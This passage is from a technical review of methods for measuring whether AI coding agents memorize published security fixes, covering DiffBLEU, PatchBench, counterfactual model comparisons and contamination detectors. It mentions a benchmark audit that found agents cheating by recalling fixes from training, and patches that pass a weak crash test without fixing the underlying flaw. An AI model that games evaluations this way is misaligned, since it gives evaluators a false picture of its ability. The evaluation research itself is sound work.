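The answer with the log call contains the whole developer patch but would fall just short of the threshold even if its context matched perfectly. The truncating answer behaves differently from the developer patch but could still pass. It would need to average about 0.88 on the two context parts, which is possible because both patches are in the same place and most of the surrounding code is unchanged.

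DiffBLEU would also miss many partial copies. BLEU penalizes a candidate that is shorter than the reference by multiplying its score by e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the candidate. Suppose a developer patch has two hunks of equal length and a model reproduces exactly one of them. The penalty factor is then e^(−1), or 0.37. If the weighted part has the same penalty, the patch scores at most 0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4 = 0.62. So DiffBLEU can detect a whole fix in slightly altered form, but it would not flag a patch that reproduces only half of it.

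### The OpenEXR patch

Codex's fix for OpenEXR has the same check as the developers' patch, but it adds a comment and uses a different error message. A raw token comparison would count the comment and the message as differences, which shows why Shen and colleagues wanted this kind of score.

DiffBLEU deletes the comment and replaces both messages with a placeholder. The check that remains in the first hunk matches, and the code around it is the same in both versions. The developer patch has no counterpart to Codex's second hunk, so that hunk's tokens lower the first two parts of the score.

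None of the details that DiffBLEU ignores suggest memorization here. Codex wrote its own comment and wording, as a programmer who had never seen the fix would have had to do.

### Results on SEC-bench

Shen and colleagues applied DiffBLEU to patches for SEC-bench, a benchmark of memory errors in C and C++ programs. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 200 tasks from 29 projects. The agent receives the project's code and a sanitizer report, the output of a memory-checking tool built into the program. The report names the type of error and lists the functions that were running when the program crashed (the crash stack). A patch passes if the program compiles and the input that caused the crash no longer triggers the report.

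In 2025, the best agent that Lee and colleagues tested passed 34.0% of the patching tasks. Shen and colleagues later tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer version of the benchmark with 300 tasks, and it passed 97.3%. They wanted to know whether memorized fixes had contributed to that score.

They tested each of three models in two settings. In the first, the model received only some macros and the function or structure that the developers had changed, and it wrote a patch without running anything. In the second, the model worked as an agent with the full repository, the sanitizer report, the crashing input and the commands to build and test the program. The agents were Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenHands, an open-source framework. The table gives the share of patches that scored above 0.75, and its last column has the results on PatchBench, described below.

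| Model and agent | Model alone, SEC-bench | Agent, SEC-bench | Agent, PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

On SEC-bench, the average is 11% for the models alone and 25% for the agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, whose figures may differ.

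### Memory or convergence

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents collect better context from the repository, which could help the model produce more of what it memorized. This is plausible, but better context also helps a model find the correct fix without remembering it. An agent can also run the program, see that its first attempt failed and try again. If correct patches tend to look alike, an agent that writes more correct patches will also write more that resemble the developers'.

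If all of Codex's flagged patches were among the 97.3% that passed, then about 23% of its passing patches were flagged. If the same proportion holds for GPT-5.6 Sol working alone, a pass rate of about 37% would be enough to produce its 8.3% flagged rate, and pass rates could explain the difference between the two settings without memorization. Comparing only the patches that pass in each setting would test this explanation.

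Retrieval is a third possibility, since Le and colleagues list SEC-bench among the collections that include the project's full history.

The instructions may also make the patches more alike, because two programmers who both aim for the shortest possible fix will often write the same one. A real fix is often spread over several commits and mixed with unrelated changes, so Lee and colleagues had an AI agent extract the relevant parts and keep the result as concise as possible. If no suitable commit existed, or the existing fixes failed, the agent wrote its own patch. The researchers then compared the results with the official patches. They also prompt agents in their benchmark to make minimal changes.

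Shen and colleagues call these references developer patches. If they compared the AI patches with these references, a few of their matches may be with text that no developer wrote. The reference patches in the original version change 17.3 lines on average, but one changes 650, so a typical patch is probably shorter than the average.

The location of the patches is evidence against widespread memorization. In 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers fixed code outside the functions on the crash stack. A model that had memorized such a fix could have changed the same code. But in 64% of these tasks, Codex stopped the crash with a patch that modified a function on the crash stack. Some of those patches may also have changed the code that the developers fixed, but Codex must have derived many of them from the sanitizer report.

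One example is a 2022 flaw in mruby's Ruby compiler, which is supposed to pack a call's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more. When two more values follow the ordinary arguments, packing should start at 13 ordinary arguments, but the compiler's threshold was 14. The developers corrected the threshold. The agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, in the part of mruby that runs the compiled code. This stopped the crash, but the compiler still produced the wrong instructions. The agent did not reproduce the developers' fix, although it was short and had been public for years.

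In the other 208 tasks, the crash stack includes a function that the developers changed. An agent can find that function from the crash report, so putting its check there is weak evidence that it memorized the fix.

Lee and colleagues had tested for contamination differently, by comparing how well two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, patched 15 vulnerabilities from before each model's training cutoff and 15 from after it. GPT-4o patched 33.3% of the earlier flaws and 40.0% of the later ones, while Haiku patched 20.0% and 13.3%. A statistical test on all their results found no significant difference (*p* = 0.27). Each model's two rates differ by only one task, and with so few tasks the test could have detected only a very large effect of memorization.

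### How reliable the threshold is

Shen and colleagues checked DiffBLEU against human judgment. They drew 100 tasks from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and had the model Kimi K2.6 write a patch for each. Three security researchers independently judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developer patch, considering its control flow, variables, statements and error handling, and the majority vote determined the label. Shen and colleagues used these labels to set thresholds for DiffBLEU and other measures, including exact match, ROUGE and CodeBLEU.

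They then repeated the procedure on another 100 tasks to see whether the thresholds still worked. DiffBLEU separated similar from dissimilar patches better than the other measures. It had no false positives and a false omission rate of 1.1%, meaning that the labellers had judged 1.1% of the patches it did not flag to be similar.

These labels record how similar an AI patch is to the developers' patch, not whether the AI memorized it. A score could therefore agree perfectly with the labellers and still fail to distinguish any memorized patch from one produced independently.

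Even as a measure of similarity, DiffBLEU may be less precise than "no false positives" suggests. Judging by the published false omission rate of 1.1%, the sample of 100 most likely contained one miss among about 91 unflagged patches, which leaves about nine flagged patches. Finding no errors among nine is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 28% (a one-sided 95% bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/9)). Because the published rate is rounded, the number of flagged patches could be anywhere from 5 to 13, which would put the bound between 45% and 21%.

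If 28% of the flagged patches on SEC-bench were false positives, the share of agent patches that closely resemble the developers' would fall from 25% to about 18%, which is still substantial. The actual error rate could differ from 28%, because the calibration used a different model and different tasks.

### Moving and rewriting the vulnerabilities

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 projects. Shen and colleagues selected vulnerabilities from ARVO that the developers had fixed outside the crash stack. They also required that, when the program first reaches the fixed code, its call stack overlap with the crash stack by no more than half. An agent therefore can't find the right place to patch just by reading the sanitizer report. The researchers then changed each vulnerability in three ways.

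The first method transplants the flaw into a newer version of its project by reversing the developer patch. A program uses binary search to find the newest version in which the code compiles with the flaw restored, the original input causes the same error, and the developer patch stops that error. If the surrounding lines have changed too much to find where a hunk belongs, the program tries again with fewer lines of context.

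The developer patch still works at this point, so the next step is to mutate the code around the flaw. Automatic tools rename variables, rewrite loops, swap blocks and operands, and insert confusing code without changing what the program does. Another tool makes one more change for each hunk, such as moving a condition into a new function. The researchers repaired any mutation that broke the program.

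Finally, they wrote a reference patch for the altered code, starting from the mutated developer patch. They removed unrelated changes and discarded tasks in which the developer patch had not fixed the actual flaw. In one such case, a commit to the graphics library Skia stopped the crash only by changing how the testing tool interpreted its input.

On PatchBench, the share of flagged patches fell to between 0.0% and 1.4%, or at most three patches per agent. We would expect this drop if agents had memorized fixes for SEC-bench and could no longer use them. But PatchBench also differs from SEC-bench in other ways that would reduce similarity to the developers' patches.

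The location of the fixes is probably the most important of these. All the PatchBench fixes lie outside the crash stack, compared with 92 of the 300 in SEC-bench. About 40% of the agents' patches on PatchBench scored exactly zero, which Shen and colleagues take to mean that they changed entirely different places from the reference patch. A patch to the wrong function will not resemble the reference, whether or not the agent remembers other fixes. Those 92 SEC-bench tasks would be a fairer baseline than all 300.

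Mutation also changes the reference patch. If the tools swap the operands in the invented check, the reference becomes `if (cap < len) return -1;`. An agent that writes the more natural `if (len > cap) return -1;` then scores 0.43 on the changed tokens instead of 0.60, even if it worked out the fix independently. Mutation therefore reduces coincidental matches as well as memorized ones.

Giving the agents original, transplanted and mutated versions of the same vulnerabilities could separate these effects. If the patches became less similar to the developers' only when the code changed, and the agents still fixed the flaws just as often, memorization would be a better explanation.

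The scores on PatchBench also suggest that agents don't need memorized fixes to stop a crash. Codex passed the original crash test on 97.2% of the PatchBench tasks, almost the same as on SEC-bench, although none of its patches closely resembled the reference. When Shen and colleagues added tests with other crashing inputs and with normal inputs, the share of tasks it solved dropped to 59.2%. Codex's high score on SEC-bench may therefore be due largely to how easy its test is to pass.

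Shen and colleagues say they measure only one visible form of contamination, in which an agent reproduces a published fix, and they don't claim to identify memorized training data. But they call every patch above the threshold "memorized", which a similarity score can't establish.

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) used altered flaws that were closer to the originals. It tested 14 models, all now old, on 15 real Java vulnerabilities and 41 artificial ones, which earlier researchers had made by altering the fixed code until the same test failed in the same way. The models patched the real vulnerabilities more successfully. Memorization could explain this, since only the real ones have a published fix.

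However, 23 of the 41 artificial vulnerabilities came from three real ones, so a few difficult cases could have lowered the average. The artificial flaws may also be harder to notice. In one, the code still has the developers' check against unsafe file paths, but it examines the wrong variable, whereas in the real vulnerability the check is missing.

### Other comparisons with human patches

Earlier studies also compared AI security patches with human ones, but they usually treated similarity as a sign of quality. *VulnLLMEval* (2024) describes a framework that scores patches for Linux kernel vulnerabilities with CodeBLEU, ROUGE and a measure of code complexity. ROUGE, originally designed to score text summaries, counts the word sequences that two texts share. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, even if other tokens come in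 between.

*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2025) goes a step further and uses similarity to choose between patches. Ten older open models each propose a fix for a kernel flaw, and the system selects the one with the highest score:

*S* = 0.2 · ROUGE + 0.2 · CodeBLEU + 0.3 · complexity + 0.3 · length

Zibaeirad and Vieira give the two similarity scores lower weights because the scores don't fully reflect whether a patch works. This system would tend to score a memorized patch higher than an original one of equal quality. In one setting, the model also receives the developers' description of the fix, so a close match may come from the prompt rather than the training data.

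*Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) tests whether similarity to the developer patch predicts success. The researchers chose 124 vulnerabilities that developers had fixed with a single hunk inside one function, and told an AI agent exactly where to make the change. Of the agent's 111 patches that compiled, 86 passed the tests and 25 failed. CodeBLEU similarity to the developer patch did not reliably distinguish the patches that passed from those that failed. One likely reason is that the researchers compared whole patched functions, in which the unchanged code outweighs a small fix.

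This result matters for audits because a patch that doesn't work can get a high CodeBLEU score. Garg and Degiovanni avoided similarity scores for the same reason and instead ran tests that exploit the vulnerability.

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) also relied on tests, and used the number of tests the human patch passed as the baseline for a working program. A version of Google's Gemini Flash (the paper names both 2.0 and 3.0) wrote the study's 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities. Of these patches, 79 (24.8%) fixed the flaw and passed all the tests. The model fixed none of the flaws in one large category, input validation. Al-Maamari argues from these low rates that memorization is not driving the results.

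The low success rates rule out a model that remembers most of the fixes. They don't show how the model produced the 79 successful patches, and some of the failures could easily be partly remembered fixes. Low success and memorization can also occur together. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* audits a security benchmark and reports that agents performed much worse on security than on basic functionality, and that recall from training was the most common confirmed form of cheating.

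Developers' tests can put an upper limit on how many fixes an agent has reproduced in full. Le and colleagues collected 112 vulnerabilities in C, C++, Go and Rust projects whose developers had added or changed a test when they fixed the flaw. They confirmed that each developer patch passes its own test, so an agent that reproduced the patch exactly should pass too. In these experiments, they deleted the project's history to keep the agents from finding the fix there.

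| Model | Stops the original crash | Passes the developers' test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 failed the developers' test on 39.3% of the vulnerabilities, so it can't have fully reproduced the developers' patch in those cases. It may have reproduced the patch in some of the others, but a patch it worked out independently could also pass the test.

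For the Go projects, Le and colleagues also measured the effect of giving the Sonnet 4.0 agent a short program that triggers the flaw. The share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' test, which reflects the behaviour they intended, rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. This result doesn't show why agents' patches resemble the developers' patches more than those from models alone do, because it doesn't use DiffBLEU and the agent had the whole repository in both cases.

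## Comparing models that saw the code with models that did not

Testing a model that never saw the fix is the most direct way to find out whether a model that trained on it would have written the same fix anyway. Suppose two models are alike except that only one trained on the developer patch for the invented function, and each repairs the function 100 times. If the model that saw the patch writes `if (len > cap) return -1;` 90 times and the other writes it 40 times, then training on the patch accounts for about 50 of the 90. This comparison measures how much the training mattered, but nobody could tell which 50 lines came from it because all 90 are identical.

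*TRAP* (2026), a paper on language models that memorize private data, describes the general form of this comparison. For a piece of training data *x*,

counterfactual memorization of *x* = average probability of *x* under models that trained on it − average probability of *x* under models that did not

Both groups of models train on the same kind of data, so anything they could learn about *x* from the rest of it cancels out in the comparison. The models trained without *x* provide *q* in the Bayes calculation for matching patches, which is the chance of a match without memory of the patch.

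The drawback is that estimating the two averages takes many trained models. Comparing a single pair takes much less compute but gives a noisy estimate, because two models also differ by chance.

### Testing for memorized behaviour

Meeus and colleagues, in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, kept costs down by using existing models. Developers of open models often publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The researchers took one checkpoint from before a model trained on a certain collection of code, the reference model, and one from afterwards, the target model. They did this for OLMo-3 at 32 and 7 billion parameters, and for the older models StarCoder and CrystalCoder. The OLMo-3 tests covered Python, Java, C, Rust and Go, and the others covered only Python.

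They wanted functions whose owners would mind a leak, so they had a language model pick out those with specific logic, such as a company's pricing rules. Only 7% to 10% qualified. The final samples had 5,000 functions of 10 to 50 lines from each collection, or fewer for Rust and Go. Each model received a function's name and parameters, with up to 250 tokens of preceding code, and wrote the rest, always choosing the most probable next token.

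Let *x* be the original function, *x_T* the target model's version and *x_R* the reference model's version. The target has memorized the function's behaviour if three conditions hold:

1. SIM_func(*x*, *x_T*) ≥ 0.8, so the target's version behaves like the original.
2. SIM_text(*x*, *x_T*) < 0.75, so its text is clearly different. The text score is BLEU.
3. SIM_func(*x*, *x_R*) < 0.8, so the reference's version does not behave like the original.

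Functional similarity is the share of test inputs on which two functions give the same result:

SIM_func(*x*, *x\**) = (1/*N*) · Σ 1[Exec(*x*, *I_k*) = Exec(*x\**, *I_k*)]

Here *N* is the number of inputs, *I_k* is one input together with any files or settings the function reads, and Exec is everything the run visibly does. The bracket equals 1 if the two runs match exactly and 0 otherwise.

An AI agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, wrote ten inputs for each function, with instructions to base them only on the original. The researchers accepted a score only if at least eight inputs ran without error, reached 80% of the function's lines and produced at least two different results. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote the inputs and the missing definitions and had one chance to correct its errors, gave a usable score for 12.8% of the functions in one Python collection, compared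 with 90.2% for the agent. The scores also depend somewhat on the agent, with a correlation of 0.79 between those from Claude Code and those from Codex with GPT-5.5.

### How much the models memorized

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions met all three conditions. OLMo-3-32B had the highest rates, from 1.0% to 3.4% depending on the collection, with the highest for C and Rust. The smaller OLMo-3 memorized 0.7% to 2.8%, while StarCoder and CrystalCoder memorized 0.3% to 0.5%. Meeus and colleagues suggest that the older models may score lower partly because they write fewer working functions. When the researchers looked for near-verbatim copies instead, they found that 0.3% to 1.0% of functions were memorized in the same counterfactual sense.

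One memorized function calculates a sales commission. The prompt contained only the function's name and its parameters, a city and a sales volume. The original function lists commission rates for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. The target model wrote rates for the same three Bulgarian cities, with the same sales thresholds, in code organized quite differently (BLEU 0.26). The reference model wrote made-up rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. Nothing in the prompt pointed to Bulgarian cities, so the target model almost certainly learned them in the extra training.

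A C function that identifies a credit card's brand from its first digits is less convincing evidence of memorization. The target model's version matched the original on nine of ten inputs, while the reference model's version matched it on none. But the first digits used by each card brand are public knowledge, and the target may have learned them from another file in the same collection.

For OLMo-3-32B, the text score missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that the text score did flag did not behave like the original. In one of these, the target copied almost word for word a function that fetches book ratings from Goodreads, but replaced the secret access key with a variable name. BLEU was 0.88 and the functional score was zero. Most people would call that a copy, but an auditor who only ran the code would have missed it.

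Some of the functions counted as memorized are probably noise. Of the C functions with a usable score, the target reproduced the behaviour of 8.1% and the reference 6.3%, so the extra training raised the total by 1.8 percentage points. Yet 3.4% of C functions counted as memorized, so the reference must have reproduced at least 1.6% that the target got wrong. The target may have forgotten some of those during its extra training, and others may differ by chance. If chance differences are equally common in both directions, the extra training might explain only about half of the 3.4%.

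### Copies and variants in the training data

Meeus and colleagues also counted how often similar code occurred in the target's extra training data. They counted near-copies, which share much of the function's text, separately from variants, which have similar embeddings but share little text. The table gives the averages for Python and OLMo-3-32B.

| How the target reproduced the function | Near-copies | Variants |
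|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Same behaviour, different text | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

Near-copies in the training data predicted verbatim reproduction in all five languages, while variants predicted reproduction of only the code's behaviour. Removing duplicate text, as many developers do, would therefore leave in most of the code associated with functional memorization.

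Security fixes have both near-copies and variants. Maintainers create near-copies when they copy a fix into older releases, and programmers in different projects create variants when they each add a length check before copying data. A model trained on 80 variants of a check may have learned how to write such checks, which most people would call skill. The experiment can't distinguish this skill from memory of one particular function, because the reference model wasn't trained on the function or on the variants in that collection.

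### Clone metrics as substitutes for execution

Because running the code takes minutes per function, Meeus and colleagues tested whether faster measures could find the same matches. The target model had reproduced the behaviour of 89 of the 4,510 Python functions they used, or 1.97%. They set each measure's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions, then counted how many of the 89 it found.

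Precision depends on this 1.97% as well as on the measure. If *π* is the share of functions that truly match, then

precision = (recall × *π*) / (recall × *π* + false positive rate × (1 − *π*))

For the best judge, which found 68% of the matches, this gives

0.68 × 0.0197 / (0.68 × 0.0197 + 0.01 × 0.9803) ≈ 58%

A text score that finds 28% of the true matches has a precision of about 36%. The judge would flag about 61 functions correctly and 44 incorrectly, while the text score would flag about 25 correctly and 44 incorrectly. The last column of the table below shows the precision of each measure, calculated with the same formula.

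| Measure | Matches found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Text scores (BLEU, edit distance, longest shared string) | 26–29% | 34–37% |
| Syntax-tree edit distance | 30% | 38% |
| CodeBLEU | 34% | 40% |
| Embeddings, four models | 27–30% | 35–38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge, three prompts | 45–60% | 47–55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, three prompts | 37–68% | 43–58% |

The structural scores and embeddings did little better than plain text comparison. In one Rust example, CodeBLEU scored both the target model's version and the reference model's version at 0.61, although the target's version matched the original on every input and the reference's version matched on none. The reference's version called outdated library functions and returned the wrong pair of values.

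The prompt strongly affected how many matches the judges found. Sonnet found 68% of the matches when asked whether two functions encode the same logic, but only 37% when asked for a score based on grammatical structure.

An auditor can raise precision by accepting fewer matches. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best judge still found 49% of the true matches, which gives a precision of about 91%. BLEU found 15%, which gives a precision of about 75%. These figures are rough because there were only 89 true matches, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 49% is 38% to 60%.

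The results for Python don't carry over to C, the language of many vulnerability benchmarks. At a 1% false positive rate, the best Llama judge found 30% of the C matches and BLEU found 15%. Their precision was still higher than for Python, at about 72% and 57%, because true matches were more common in the C test, making up 8.1% of the functions. An auditor who quotes a detector's precision therefore has to say how common matches were in the test.

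A match here means that the target model's function behaves like the original, whether or not the reference model's function does too. Only about half of the 89 Python matches also met the other two conditions. If the judge is no better at finding these matches than the others, roughly 30% of the functions it flags would be memorized.

### Detectors that work with a single model

Outsiders rarely have a reference model for a commercial system, so researchers have built training-data detectors, which use a single model's predictions to estimate whether it was trained on a given text. Most start with the probability that the model assigns to the text, which tends to be higher for text it was trained on.

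*Investigating Training Data Detection in AI Coders* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on eight older code models. Its test set, CodeSnitch, has 9,000 functions in Python, Java and C++, each labelled as seen or unseen. The seen functions come from code that the models very probably trained on, and the unseen ones come from GitHub repositories created after 1 January 2024.

On the Python functions, six of the detectors had an average area under the curve of 0.56 to 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. One of the six compares each model with a smaller one from the same family. The smaller model has probably trained on much of the same code, so this is not a true counterfactual comparison, and subtracting the smaller model's score removes some of the signal.

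The seventh detector, ReCaLL, reached 0.80. It measures how the probability of a function changes when unseen functions come before it in the prompt. Those unseen functions are all recent, like the rest of the unseen sample, so they may make other recent code easier to predict, and ReCaLL could be detecting the age of the code. Li, Liu and colleagues took the preceding functions from different repositories and got almost the same result, but those repositories were also new. Comparing a pair of models avoids this problem because both are tested on the same function.

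The researchers then altered the seen functions according to the clone types, to find out whether detectors would still recognize them. These are the results for the model StarCoder2-7B on Python:

| Change to the seen functions | Plain probability | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| New layout (Type-1) | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Names replaced by synonyms (Type-2) | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| One line in ten rewritten (Type-3) | 0.52 | 0.77 |
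| Half the lines rewritten (Type-3) | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| New names and one line in five rewritten | 0.47 | 0.70 |

A score below 0.5 means the altered functions look less familiar to the model than code it has never seen. Part of this drop occurs because automatic edits make any code look odd. When the researchers renamed variables in both the seen and unseen functions, plain probability scored 0.62, about the same as on the originals.

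In CodeSnitch's length test, plain probability scored lower on shorter code, with 0.54 for functions of 100 to 200 tokens and 0.62 for functions of 200 to 300. A ten-token check covers much less code than any function in that test.

These detectors also respond to code that merely resembles the training data. In *An Exploratory Study Into Polarized Augment Calibration for Membership Inference*, Koohestani (2026) tested three models on Java and found that the method flagged near-matches to the training data almost as well as exact matches. That would help an auditor find a fix that the model saw in an older release. But like a loose search of the training data, the method could hardly distinguish the patched function from the vulnerable one.

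### The form and timing of exposure

It may also matter whether a model saw a fix in a repaired file or in a commit. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how such differences affect code translation, code generation and code summarization. They trained small models from scratch with and without leaked test material, which makes this a true counterfactual comparison. The leaks contained only the question, only the answer, both in separate places, or both as a pair.

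LLaMA and StarCoder were too large to retrain, so the researchers compared leaked tasks with altered versions of the same tasks, which gives weaker evidence. For these models, only paired leaks had an effect, raising code generation scores by 6% to 22%. Small GPT-2 models also scored higher on leaked material when tested directly, but the advantage disappeared after extensive fine-tuning on other examples.

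If repair works the same way, training on commits would inflate scores more than training on repaired files. But a repaired file contains nearly all of the vulnerable code, so a model that saw only the repaired file has also seen most of the repair task's input.

The effect of exposure can also fade and return. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares clean and contaminated versions of small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The contaminated model's score rose sharply when it trained on the leaked problems, then fell back to the clean model's level with more training. After fine-tuning on the task, a gap of up to 4% reappeared for the smallest model. Meeus and colleagues tested OLMo-3 right after the training stage that contained the code, so rates could be quite different in a finished product.

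### Seen and unseen fixes

A search found no study that applied the two-model design to vulnerability fixes or any other bug fixes. The closest work compares fixes that a model has probably seen with fixes that it probably hasn't. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for general bug-fixing benchmarks in two steps.

The first step tests whether the model trained on a project at all. NiCad and other tools find passages that recur in the project's code. BenchChecker gives the model the start of such a passage and checks whether any of many attempts produces a particular rare word that comes next. Suppose the model gets *k* of *n* words right, and its usual success rate on projects it has never seen is *P*₀. The probability of doing at least this well by chance is

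*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *P*₀^*i* · (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

The best value of *P*₀ for Python was about 0.08. With that value, a model that recovered 5 of 20 words would have a *p*-value of about 0.018, which is good evidence that it was trained on the project. The unseen projects serve the same purpose as the reference model in the two-model design.

The second step uses the project's public history to check whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the two steps together usually had an area under the curve of around 0.9. (One of the three is StarCoder, which Wu and colleagues say trained on version 2 of a collection called The Stack. Yang, Lin and colleagues say version 1.2, so some of its labels may be wrong.)

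Detectors based on probability scored close to 0.5 on the same fixes. One fix in the astronomy library Astropy changes a single value from `1` to `right`, and these detectors gave the code nearly the same score before and after the change. BenchChecker identified the fix because its second step doesn't use the model. For the same reason, it detects exposure but can't show whether the model has memorized the fix.

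Wu and colleagues then applied the method to a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python bugs. The top system fixed 264 of the 326 bugs whose fixes its model had probably seen (81%) and 130 of the other 174 (75%). Among bugs that would take a person one to four hours, it fixed 10 of the 17 whose fixes the model had probably seen (59%) and 9 of the other 25 (36%). Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory for harder bugs, but these groups are so small that the gap could easily be due to chance.

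The seen and unseen groups also contain different bugs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that comparing scores on an older and a newer benchmark doesn't isolate memorization, because the tasks change too. A similar problem arises here because a fix counts as unseen if developers had removed or rewritten it before the cutoff, which may happen more often in complicated code.

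Systems often failed to repair a bug even when they had seen its fix. For 30 bugs whose fixes they had probably seen, all ten leading systems failed. They looked for the bug in the wrong place in 16 of these cases and fixed only part of it in eight.

### Applying the two-model design to a security fix

The conditions that Meeus and colleagues set would not work unchanged on a fix, because here too the surrounding code affects the scores more than the fix does. The unpatched version of the invented function has a BLEU score of about 0.84 against the patched one, above the limit of 0.75, and it can score 0.9 for behaviour, as it would with HyClone. A reference model that fixed nothing would then count as having reproduced the fix, so nothing the target model produced could count as memorized.

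An experiment on fixes would need to compare only the changed code and choose inputs that trigger the flaw. Comparing the text would still require care. Shen and colleagues warn that general similarity scores are unreliable on patches, partly because they don't handle multiple hunks.

Differences in training data also complicate the comparison with the reference model. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that their target models trained on much more than the functions in the study, so some of the apparent memorization could be better programming ability. A model trained on thousands of additional C files will probably fix more C vulnerabilities, including ones whose fixes it never saw. Researchers could estimate this effect by also testing the target and reference models on similar flaws whose fixes were missing from the extra data.

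A capable reference model will also fix many flaws without having seen the developer patch, and any correct repair may behave exactly like that patch. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, attributes 47 of the agent patches that resembled the original fix to six bugs with so few possible solutions that independent repairs converge. For bugs like these, both models would produce working fixes, and the functional test would find no memorization even if the target had memorized the developer patch.

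If a target model reproduces details that don't affect whether the fix works, such as the developers' error message, much more often than the reference model does, better programming ability would not explain the difference.

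## Tests that alter the code or withhold information

Besides scoring the similarity of a finished patch, researchers can change the task and see whether the model still succeeds. They may rewrite the faulty code, point to the wrong line, or leave out information that a programmer would need. A model that depends on memory should react differently from one that works out the fix, but researchers disagree about how. Some take a drop in success on rewritten code as a sign of memorization, reasoning that the model no longer recognizes the bug. Others see memorization when the answer stays the same, reasoning that the model repeats the known fix whatever the code looks like.

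### Rewriting the code around a bug

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) rewrites buggy Java code without changing how it behaves. Most of the bugs come from Defects4J, a collection of 854 bugs that researchers have used since 2014, and the rest from GitBug-Java, which has 199 bugs from 2023. The tool makes nine kinds of change, such as replacing names with synonyms, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, swapping the two sides of a comparison, and moving an `else if` into a nested `if`.

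Each model received the faulty function, its documentation, a failing test and the error trace. The researchers prompted it ten times with the original function and ten times with the rewritten one. A prompt succeeded if at least one proposed patch compiled and passed all the tests. These are the success rates on Defects4J:

| Model | Bugs counted | Original | Rewritten | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
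| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |

The paper's abstract gives these drops as 4.1% to 15.98%, but the figures are percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-4o lost 6% of its successes and Llama lost 46%.

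Some of the drop comes from how the researchers chose the bugs. They counted only bugs that a model had solved at least once in the ten original prompts, so lucky successes raise the original rate but not the rewritten one. Suppose a model has a 7.5% chance of repairing any bug, whether or not the code is rewritten. In ten prompts it will solve about 54% of the bugs at least once, and its average success rate on those bugs will be 0.075 / 0.54, or about 13.9%. On the rewritten versions it will still average 7.5%. StarCoder2's actual rates were 13.9% and 6.1%, so this effect could explain most of its drop. On average, the effect is at most ten percentage points multiplied by the share of counted bugs that the model solved exactly once, so it can't explain all of Llama's 16-point drop.

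GitBug-Java was meant to test the models on bugs they were less likely to have seen. On the rewritten versions, Claude gained 0.3 points and GPT-4o gained 1.8, while GPT-4o mini lost 8.7, more than it had lost on Defects4J. None of these changes was statistically significant, because the three models had solved only 37, 17 and 15 of the bugs. The models may also have trained on many of the fixes, which date from January to October 2023, since De Koning and colleagues put the models' training cutoffs in October and November of that year.

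They also tested whether models lost more on code that they found familiar. Their measure was negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for each token *x_i* is

NLL(*x_i*) = −log *p*(*x_i* | the tokens before it)

A low average means that the code is predictable to the model, perhaps because the model trained on it. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing* (2024) had used this measure on bug benchmarks and reported strong signs that codegen-multi had memorized Defects4J, but only limited signs for Llama 3.1. Surprisingly, Llama 3.1 had the largest drop in the later experiment.

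The NLL analysis covers only the four open models because it requires the probability of each token. Among the more predictable half of the bugs, models lost more performance on more predictable files. The rank correlations were 0.17 for Llama, 0.22 for Mistral, 0.30 for Gemma and 0.40 for StarCoder2, though the StarCoder2 result was not statistically significant. The abstract calls this a strong correlation, but squaring the coefficients suggests that predictability accounts for only about 3% to 16% of the variation in rank.

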